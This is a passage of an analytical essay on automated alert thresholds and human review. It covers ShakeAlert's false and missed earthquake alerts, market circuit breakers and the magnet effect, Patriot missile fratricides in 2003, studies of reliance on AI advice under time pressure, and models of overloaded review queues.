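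*How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (*Science*, 2019) is more cautious. It notes that knowledge of how people react often rests on anecdotes, and argues that authorities should warn the public only when the benefits outweigh the risks and users are prepared. *What to expect when you are expecting earthquake early warning* (Minson, Cochran and colleagues, 2022) proposes telling people in advance how often alerts will come and how accurate they will be.

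In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 quake caused damage and injuries in Mendocino County, California. People in Oakland, Berkeley and Concord received alerts but felt little. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explained that the minimum threshold for delivering an alert was "weak" shaking. Palma's *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (2026) reported that phones also sounded in northern Nevada, more than 180 miles from the epicentre. By the standard of the 2022 study, these were precautionary alerts that resulted from a low threshold, but many recipients had no way of knowing that.

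### An alert for an earthquake that never happened

Choosing a different threshold does not account for an alert about a quake that did not occur. On 4 December 2025 at 8:06 a.m., ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, and USGS cancelled it several minutes later (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*).

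USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation of the false alert. ShakeAlert misread data from five seismometers near the state border as an earthquake. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data centres, a fourth had a broken instrument, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. ShakeAlert had safeguards against such signals, but they were insufficient.

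EPIC's four-station minimum protects against false alerts only if station errors are independent. Here one communications fault corrupted three stations at once, so two unrelated errors were enough to push the count past four. The Alert Pause could not have helped much either, because it works when better data arrive within five seconds. The Bay Area is far outside the 100 km radius, so the false readings presumably outlasted the pause. Staff could not have stopped the alert because they review ShakeAlert messages only after they are sent, and only when the estimated magnitude is 4.0 or more.

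Members of Congress wrote to USGS to complain of confusion among emergency managers and the public and to ask about the criteria for sending alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). In its account of 13 January 2026, USGS said it was still changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping detection extremely fast. Requiring more stations to agree would delay alerts by seconds in every real earthquake. Requiring that the agreeing stations not all depend on one communications link might add less delay.

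The record up to then suggests that missed quakes have been the more common failure. From October 2019 to September 2023, ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts and missed 12 earthquakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025). It put seven of the twelve in the wrong place and underestimated the size of the other five, partly because they struck at the edge of the sensor network or beyond it. The federal phone alerts often arrived after the shaking had started. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) likewise found that the four quakes of magnitude 4.5 or more for which the system produced no solution were at the edges of its area. In those places, more sensors would help more than any change of threshold.

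## Stock market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that makes an exchange stop trading once prices have moved by a set amount. As with earthquake alerts, nobody has time to check each case, so the operator must choose the threshold beforehand. Unlike an earthquake alert threshold, a circuit breaker's threshold can affect the event that triggers it, because traders know how far prices must fall before trading stops and some may sell sooner as a result.

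### The American rule and its revisions

US circuit breakers are based on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large companies. If the index falls 7% below its previous close, every US stock and options exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close.

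The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, explains how a halt works. A computer system reads the index once a second and notifies the exchanges when it crosses a level, and each exchange then halts trading in the shares it lists. Each halt in March 2020 stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 options series. The only manual step is at CME, a futures exchange in Chicago, where staff stop trading when they hear of the halt on a conference call. (Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.) This manual step took about a minute in March 2020, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

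The first version of the rule came after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A presidential commission argued that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges have since changed the levels that trigger a halt several times.

| Approved | Index | First halt | Second halt | Closure for the day |
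|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points (12%), 1 hour | 400 points (19%), 2 hours | No separate level |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 points (5.4%), 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%), 1 hour | No separate level |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, up to 1 hour | 20%, up to 2 hours | 30% |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% |

The early levels were set in points, so they became stricter as the Dow rose. The 350-point trigger was a fall of 5.4% when the exchanges proposed it, but only 4.5% by 27 October 1997, when the breaker stopped the market for the first time. Trading halted at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. The Dow then fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second level. Because less than an hour of trading remained, the market closed for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, later noted that the Dow had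 fallen by as large a percentage as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945. They found little evidence that the market had been short of buyers. The 1997 halt was a false positive, and in 1998 the exchanges raised the levels to 10%, 20% and 30%.

The next revision followed a false negative. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and then rebounded within minutes. Trading continued because the first halt required a 10% fall, and even that would not have triggered it after 2:30 p.m. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange IEX, describes a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better. The exchanges lowered the levels to 7%, 13% and 20%, applied the first two halts until 3:25 p.m., shortened them to 15 minutes and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. According to the MWCB Working Group, the industry had in effect split the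 difference between the 1997 and 1998 levels. The revisions of 1998 and 2012 thus each responded to a single afternoon, and no one seems to have estimated how much harm an unnecessary halt or a missed one does.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

One automatic halt did take place on 6 May 2010. At about 2:45 p.m., a CME safeguard called stop logic paused trading in the E-mini, a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract, for five seconds after a rapid 5% drop in its price. The Dow stopped falling at about the same time. This timing is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, but a single event cannot show that it did.

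This was an extremely short provisional action. A needless pause delays traders by only five seconds, so the exchange can trigger one on weak evidence. No person can review anything in that time, but trading programs can send in new buy orders. Connault similarly argues that 15-minute halts are designed for humans, since computers don't need that long to run an auction. Stop logic also responds to a sudden drop, while the market-wide breaker responds only to how far the market has fallen since the previous close, whether that took minutes or hours.

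The pause covered futures but not shares. About 14% of securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded at one cent. The SEC then approved circuit breakers for single stocks, and later Limit Up/Limit Down, which pauses trading in a stock when its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent level.

### China's four days

After large price swings in 2015, China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. It tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% fall in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

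According to a 2017 draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, the index reached the 5% threshold on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and took only seven minutes after the market reopened to reach 7%. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the market closed for the day 30 minutes after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

In both the Chinese rule and the American rule of 1997, the second level was only two or three percentage points below the first, and reaching it could prevent investors from trading until the next day. The MWCB Working Group reports that, in 1997, this combination was believed to have added to the selling after the first halt. An investor who might need cash before the next morning had good reason to sell as soon as the market reopened.

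If traders hurry to sell because a halt is near, the breaker helps cause the fall that triggers it. This is called the magnet effect. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the index approached a 7% fall, and recommended moving the first American threshold back to about 10%. The Chinese episode doesn't prove that the breaker caused the selling, because a market that had already fallen 5% may have been heading for 7% anyway. Separating these explanations requires either a model of the same market with and without a breaker, or a great deal of data.

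### Why a nearby halt can speed up a fall

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built such a model for the published version of the paper, and the 2017 draft sets out its basic form. The model has a riskless bond and one stock, which pays out at the end of the day. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast the payout will grow. One group has correct beliefs, while the other can overreact, becoming too hopeful after good news and too gloomy after bad. Whichever group is more optimistic borrows from the other to buy more stock than its own wealth could pay for. This borrowing is called leverage. After a run of bad news, the group with correct beliefs is usually the more optimistic one, so it is the group in debt.

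While the market is open, the optimists can manage their debt. If the price falls, they sell a little stock and repay part of the loan, and because trading is continuous, they never owe more than they own. Once the market closes, they can't sell. The stock could lose almost all its value before the end of the day, which could bankrupt a borrower. The investors in the model accept no risk of bankruptcy, so the optimists have to repay everything by the time the market closes.

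Nobody can lend if nobody borrows, so the pessimists, who had kept some of their wealth in loans, now have to hold all of it in stock. They will do so only at a price they consider fair. The price at closure therefore depends entirely on their beliefs, however little of the market's wealth they own.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. When the disagreement between the groups never changes, the draft's formula for the price S without a breaker reduces to

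1/S = w_p/S_p + w_o/S_o

where w_p and w_o are the two groups' shares of total wealth, and S_p and S_o are the prices the stock would have if only pessimists or only optimists existed. Suppose that S_p is 90, S_o is 100 and pessimists own a tenth of the wealth. Without a breaker the price is 98.9. At closure it has to be 90, or 9% lower, with no bad news at all. If pessimists own half the wealth, the price without a breaker is 94.7, and the gap is only 5%. The breaker therefore distorts prices most when pessimists are few, a result that the draft itself calls surprising.

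Investors see the closure coming, so the price doesn't drop by 9% in one step. As the market nears the threshold and closure becomes more likely, the optimists cut their debts in advance. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price both because the payout looks worse and because the halt is nearer. Prices therefore swing more near the threshold, and the market is more likely to reach it than it would be without a breaker. This increase in probability is negligible far from the threshold, grows as the price approaches it, and shrinks to zero at the very end, when the market would cross either way.

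In the model, a breaker also makes very large daily price ranges less common and medium ones more common. Someone who sets the level based on how often the market fell 5% before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will do so afterwards, and may choose a level that is too tight.

The draft deliberately assumes a market without flaws, where nobody panics and everyone has the same information. A halt cannot do much good in such a market, and the draft concludes that breakers reduce welfare because they stop people from sharing risk. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect on welfare could be positive or negative, depending on whether investors trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs. Others assume a less perfect market, including Greenwald and Stein, who argued in 1991 that a halt can bring more information to traders who would otherwise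 be guessing. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes the theory as mostly unfavourable to halts, with exceptions.

In the basic model, the market stays shut until the end of the day, much as it does at China's second level or the American 20% level. The first two American levels halt trading for only 15 minutes, which exposes a leveraged investor for a far shorter time, so the model's predictions should apply less strongly to them.

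Chen and colleagues also tested the predictions on E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. They calculated how far the market was from the nearest breaker level at each moment. As that distance shrank, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, large downward moves became more likely and trading was unusually heavy. This method meant they didn't have to wait for actual halts, which are rare. Falling markets are usually volatile with or without a breaker, however, so the pattern fits the model but does not prove it.

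### The four halts of March 2020

Between 1988 and early 2020, the U.S. circuit breaker halted the stock market on only one day. It then halted the market four times in ten days as investors reacted to news of the COVID-19 pandemic, each time after a 7% fall.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
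| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm and recommended keeping the levels. It found no magnet effect, since the index kept falling after each halt and stopped at a different point each time. This argument is weak because a magnet effect means that markets reach the threshold more often than they otherwise would, and they need not stop there. Two near misses are better evidence against a magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell 6.1% and turned back before reaching 7%, and on 16 March it fell 12.2% without reaching 13%.

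The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, examined intraday price and order data around the four halts. On average, after trading resumed, returns became steadier, selling pressure and trading costs fell, and prices carried more information. Just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive orders, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports less favourable results for the period just after a halt. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a comparison group. Right after the market reopened, prices swung more than they otherwise would have, and the gap between the best price to buy at and the best price to sell at (the spread) was wider, which makes each trade more expensive. But the halts also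 raised trading volume, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concluded that, overall, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

Part of the disagreement about costs and volatility probably comes from studies measuring different periods. The MWCB Working Group's data show that quotes were unusually volatile on the four days but settled quickly after the reopening auctions, so a study of the first moments will find a less stable market than one that averages over a longer period.

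Studies also differ in the comparisons they make. Comparing the market before and after a halt makes the breaker look more effective than it is, because a halt follows a steep fall, and conditions would tend to improve afterwards even without the halt. A comparison group helps remove this bias, but no perfect one exists when every American stock stops at once.

Another reason the evidence on the magnet effect conflicts is that both studies had little data on trading just before a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, in response to overnight or weekend news, and the one on 16 March came one second after the opening. This left traders hardly any time to rush to sell. The market drifted down to the threshold during the day only on 18 March. WFE's finding that traders held back therefore rests on very few minutes of trading, while Chen and colleagues used more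 than six years of trading but observed almost no halts. Both findings might also be right, since traders facing a 15-minute pause may prefer to wait for the reopening auction, while investors facing closure for the day may sell early.

Earlier research does not settle the question. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the empirical results as inconsistent. Most of the studies it reviews looked at single stocks or futures because market-wide halts are so rare, and many early ones used daily prices, which cannot show a rush that lasts minutes. Researchers for European regulators studied a larger sample of 10,000 halts that took place between April and December 2016. According to the law firm Shearman, they found that volatility was significantly lower and spreads were wider after the halts, and that the halts did not harm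 the way prices absorb information. The wider spreads match the American finding, so they are probably a real cost of stopping a market.

### South Korea's breaker in 2026

South Korea has since had more halts than the United States has on record. By 20 July 2026, the breaker on the KOSPI, the country's main index, had stopped trading seven times that year, more than half of all the halts in the market's history according to Edaily, a Korean financial newspaper. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes the rule. If the index stays down more than 8% for over a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes and resumes with a 10-minute auction at a single price. The same happens at 15%, and at 20% the market closes for the day.

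The KOSPI triggered the breaker again on 28 July, and the next day The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported another halt, at 12:31 p.m. Further halts followed on 15 October and on 6 November, when trading stopped at 9:03 a.m. after a fall in American technology shares. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) called the November halt the tenth of the year, but Xinhua's Chinese-language service had already called the October halt the tenth, so the total may be eleven.

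A threshold that triggers this often may be too tight for its market. In Vereckey's article, Chen advises setting the threshold in proportion to how much prices normally move in response to news, and setting it wider in emerging markets, where they move more. How unusual a 7% fall is also depends on the period. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by 0.7% on an average day, so a 7% fall was ten times the usual move. In the first week of March, the average daily move was 3.3%, so a 7% fall was only about twice the usual move. A breaker set at a fixed percentage will therefore tend to trigger repeatedly in turbulent periods, when each halt is weaker evidence that something abnormal has happened.

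Next-day prices roughly indicate whether the halts caught panics or real changes in value. If investors sold in a panic, prices should bounce back once they calm down. Edaily reported that the Korean market had often rebounded strongly the day after a halt, but that this pattern had changed in 2026. The news reports mostly blamed the falls on doubts about returns on artificial intelligence spending, which a 20-minute pause does not resolve. This suggests but does not prove that the breaker was increasingly interrupting a market that was pricing in news.

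Korea also applies its rule to two markets separately. On 15 October, the smaller KOSDAQ market halted at 12:23 p.m. and the KOSPI followed at 12:38, according to NewsTomato, a Korean news site. In those 15 minutes, investors who needed cash and could not sell KOSDAQ shares could still sell KOSPI ones. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the American rule prevents it by halting every stock exchange based on one index.

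Officials intervened only after the automatic halts. On 15 October, the head of the financial regulator called a meeting for 2:30 p.m., about two hours after trading had stopped. On 6 November, the government announced that for three months brokers would not have to enforce minimum collateral on loans for buying shares, according to Song (2026) in the newspaper ETNews. The aim was to prevent excessive forced selling, in which brokers sell customers' shares that no longer cover their loans. This emergency measure addressed the debt that drives the selling in Chen's model, which the circuit breaker leaves unchanged. Brokers could face larger losses if prices keep falling.

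### A threshold that everyone knows

An exchange announces its threshold in advance and wants traders to know it. No single trader can hold the S&P 500 at −6.9%, just short of the threshold, whereas a poster who knows the limit on a platform that removes posts can rewrite a message to score just under it. Announcing the threshold also lets people prepare, and the companies that distribute American market data test the breaker four times a year. In March 2020, stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, which the MWCB Working Group partly attributes to what traders had learned from the first three. After 9 March, some members of the earlier task force that studied the halts doubted whether it made sense to stop a market that had just opened. They changed their minds as traders got used to the rule, and the task force decided that a simple, familiar rule was better than a refined but untried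 one.

In Vereckey's article, Chen argues that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading rather than rely on the price level alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of disorder as the market neared the threshold in March 2020 and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. This more complex rule would cause fewer unnecessary halts, but investors could no longer tell when the market would stop, and someone would have to judge what counts as disorder while prices were falling.

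The rule leaves no room for judgement, so whether and when trading halts depends on how the fall is measured. On 9 March 2020 the measurement lagged the market. Connault found that a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had already fallen more than 7% by about 9:10 a.m., before the market opened. The official index uses a stock's previous closing price until the stock has traded that day, and many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange open late because part of the opening process is manual. The index therefore showed a fall of only 3.6% one second after the opening, and trading continued for more than four minutes before the fall reached 7%. With up-to-date prices for every stock, the breaker would have triggered at once.

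The exchanges considered using the fund or the futures contract as the trigger but rejected both, because one large order can distort the price of a single product. In December 2020, the fund's price jumped from about $365 to $378 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. An index of 500 stocks is slower but much harder to distort, for the same reason that ShakeAlert waits for four stations. However, the index depends on one company to calculate it, which the MWCB Working Group called a single point of failure. In 2021 there was no independent backup, although the company said it intended to set one up.

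Crossing either of the first two thresholds only pauses trading. During a halt, traders can still enter and cancel orders, and the exchange matches them in an auction when trading resumes. Connault saw large groups of orders disappear at once during the halt on 9 March, which may have been people overruling their programs. Exchanges could also reverse some mistakes, and they cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had gone through after the four halts began. People whose brokers sold their shares at the bottom have no such remedy, nor do people who needed to sell and could not.

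The 20% level is different because it closes the market until the next day. It most resembles the closure in Chen's model and the one in China, which the market reached within minutes of reopening. The S&P 500 has not triggered the 20% level since the current rule began, and the MWCB Working Group, which had no data on it, declined to say whether it has a magnet effect.

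## Patriot missile crews and the limits of human review

Earthquake alerts and circuit breakers act without human approval because nobody could respond in time. Air defence is less clear-cut because a missile crew may have a minute, which is long enough to approve or stop a shot but perhaps not to check whether the computer is right. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

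A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where operators see how the computer has classified each object on the radar. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in air that it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has studied Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls that the Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step.

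### Two friendly aircraft

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. It queried the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system that sends a signal friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and it did, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

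The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit may not have displayed. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on types from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The crew also had no wider picture of the airspace, and nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes the inquiry examined. The US Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the training had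 not focused on spotting false alarms.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. According to Hawley, commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that somebody could check again before the system fired. This human review failed ten days later.

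On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. These reports made the operators at all three sites more confident that the track was a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

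In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false track, and the officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" only to prepare for a possible shot. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. Central Command's account, in which three teams looked at the track and repeated the same error, differs on whether anyone meant to fire at that moment.

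An operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and thinks both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were watching and may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

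The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot and the other air defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's operating rules were also largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

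### Reviewing the machine or confirming it

Nine of Patriot's eleven engagements (82%) were against real missiles, so the record does not show that its alarms were generally bad. Under the cost-ratio rule, firing at those odds is right if letting a missile through is at least two-ninths as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, and commanders were worried about chemical warheads. But the 82% figure combines two kinds of alarm, and on these counts the only "anti-radiation missile" that a battery fired at was the Tornado. One case is weak evidence for an error rate, but it fits the British inquiry's view that the criteria for that category were too broad.

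What could the Tornado crew have learned in its minute? Its main check was the IFF query. The computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew was consulting evidence that the classification already included. A check multiplies the odds that a target is hostile by the ratio

P(result if hostile) / P(result if friendly)

A second unanswered IFF query barely changes the odds that a track is a missile. A missile never replies, and a friendly aircraft that has already failed to reply because its equipment is broken will almost certainly fail again, so the second silence is about equally likely in either case. The Patriot operators who shot down the F/A-18 made a related mistake when they treated similar reports from two batteries as independent confirmation. ShakeAlert's false alert in Nevada had the same weakness, because one communications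 fault had corrupted several of the stations that appeared to agree.

The inquiry thought that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also found that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have allowed a real review of the computer's classification, but the crew might have been killed if the target had been a missile.

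A person in this position mostly confirms the machine's answer, which narrows the range of scores worth reviewing. In the first section, that range ran from 0.033 to 0.45 for a reviewer who is always right, with a quarter of the harm done during the wait. If the reviewer approves half of the false alarms, it shrinks to between about 0.17 and 0.27, even if the reviewer never clears a true case. If the reviewer approves three-quarters of them, review is not worthwhile at any score.

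Hawley argues that crews could not have done much better without different preparation. Operators who spend long periods watching a system that works lose situational awareness, and they need time to recover it when something goes wrong. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had also reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules about human control.

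Giving people more control does not solve the problem if they have the same bad information. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts from the Navy's investigation. The captain decided to fire. The ship's IFF had been failing for weeks, and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's team believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown". One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other missed by one or two aircraft lengths. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the strike group's watch officer did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

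The investigation found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the news site Task & Purpose. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes it to a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser willing to challenge the decision. Such mistakes have continued. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December.

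### Experiments on advice and deadlines

In combat, it is hard to separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of broken equipment and poor training. Experiments can do this, though with much lower stakes. Rice and colleagues reported in 2008 and 2009 that people rely more on automated aids when time is short. The idea is now so widely accepted that *Offloading Score* (2026) uses it to validate a new measure of reliance on AI. Forty people built small web applications with any AI tools they liked, half of them in one hour and half in four, and a valid measure was expected to give the one-hour group higher scores. Because the study assumes that time pressure increases reliance, it cannot provide independent evidence for that effect.

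*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect directly. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Some saw an AI recommendation with an explanation before answering, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some had no help, and some had a random mix of the three. Over-reliance meant accepting wrong advice.

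In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a timer. The results were mixed, partly because people who had worked under the timer kept their new habits after it was removed. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with a timer throughout or without one. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster and over-relied on it more than the other groups did. This pattern did not appear without the timer. A Patriot display also gives its advice first, because the track appears already labelled. Asking people for their own judgement first reduces over-reliance, but it takes time that a missile crew does not have.

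Experts are also affected, but less dramatically than the Patriot cases might suggest. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall and offset some of the damage from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger because the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when hurried.

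Even then, the experts gave their own first estimates slightly more weight than the AI's. It is reasonable to give good independent advice about half the weight, so the extra reliance is a problem only when the advice is bad. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues note that the wider evidence is mixed, and that Rieger and Manzey (2022) found less reliance on automation in time-critical situations. Swaroop and colleagues cite another study in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

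These studies suggest that a deadline usually makes people rely somewhat more on automated advice, not that it makes them accept it without question. The pathologists had the image and the participants in the alien task had the rules, so both could work out an answer themselves, whereas the Patriot crews had only a symbol on a screen. Lack of independent evidence probably explains more of the shootdowns than time pressure alone, although a longer deadline would also have given the crews a chance to gather some.

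### More flags than reviewers

A Patriot crew has too little time for one item. A content moderation team may have plenty of time for each item but too many items. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for meaningful review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available.

Suppose that a platform's classifier sends 10,000 flags an hour to 100 reviewers, and that a proper check takes three minutes. Checking every flag would take 30,000 minutes of work, but the reviewers have only 6,000 minutes, enough for 2,000 flags. The coverage ratio, C/(V × L), is therefore 6,000/30,000, or 0.2. The platform would need 500 reviewers to check everything. With 100, it can leave 8,000 flags unchecked every hour or give each flag 36 seconds. If it queues the unchecked flags instead,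 the backlog after three hours will take another twelve hours to clear, even if no new flags arrive.

The shortage can be hard to see from inside. Suppose one in ten of the system's decisions is wrong, a three-minute check always finds the error, and reviewers can check 2,000 flags an hour. When 2,000 flags arrive in an hour, reviewers find all 200 errors. When 10,000 arrive, they still find 200, but 800 go undetected. A manager who tracks only the number of errors found would see no change. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, while undetected errors rise with volume.

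Naito's work concerns patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and he presents the condition as a hypothesis that still needs calibration. The best evidence he cites for it is that when a promotion reduced patent examiners' time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

If the review load grows at a compound rate, hiring only delays the overload. Multiplying capacity by κ delays it by ln κ / ln(1+g) periods, where g is the growth rate per period. In Naito's example, the load grows by 30% a year, so doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. If flags grew by 30% an hour in a crisis, the delay would be 2.6 hours. A stricter threshold also only delays the overload, because it lowers the load once and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Naito therefore recommends limiting how much material enters review, for instance by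 capping submissions per person. This argument is weaker for emergencies than for patent offices, because many surges peak within days and a delay may be enough.

### Why the bar for a check rises with the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model reviewers as a single team to which tasks arrive at random. The average wait before a task gets attention is

W = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1+c²)/2 × t

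Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, c measures how much the time per task varies, and t is the average time the team takes per task. The first factor is 1 when the team is half busy, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. A team can therefore seem to be keeping up until shortly before its queue grows unmanageable. In the example with 10,000 flags, ρ is 5, so the queue keeps growing and no stable average exists.

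A check also delays everything behind it in the queue. One three-minute check by a team of 100 sets the rest of the queue back by 1.8 seconds, which adds up to a combined delay of three minutes if 100 flags are waiting and four hours if 8,000 are. The benefit of the check stays the same, so only a riskier item justifies the longer delay. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rational policy in which scrutiny falls as the queue grows, with reviewers checking only riskier items and spending less time on each. Lykouris and Weng's rule for moderation queues follows the same logic.

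Skipping checks also creates work later. In the model, some errors that reviewers miss come back for correction, which for a platform might mean appeals. If a 36-second check lets through errors that send one case in five to a 15-minute appeal, the average case takes 3.6 minutes, longer than the proper check. Bartolucci and Vivo show that automation relieves an overloaded team only if review and the expected corrections together take less human time than doing the task by hand, and only if the team automates enough of its tasks.

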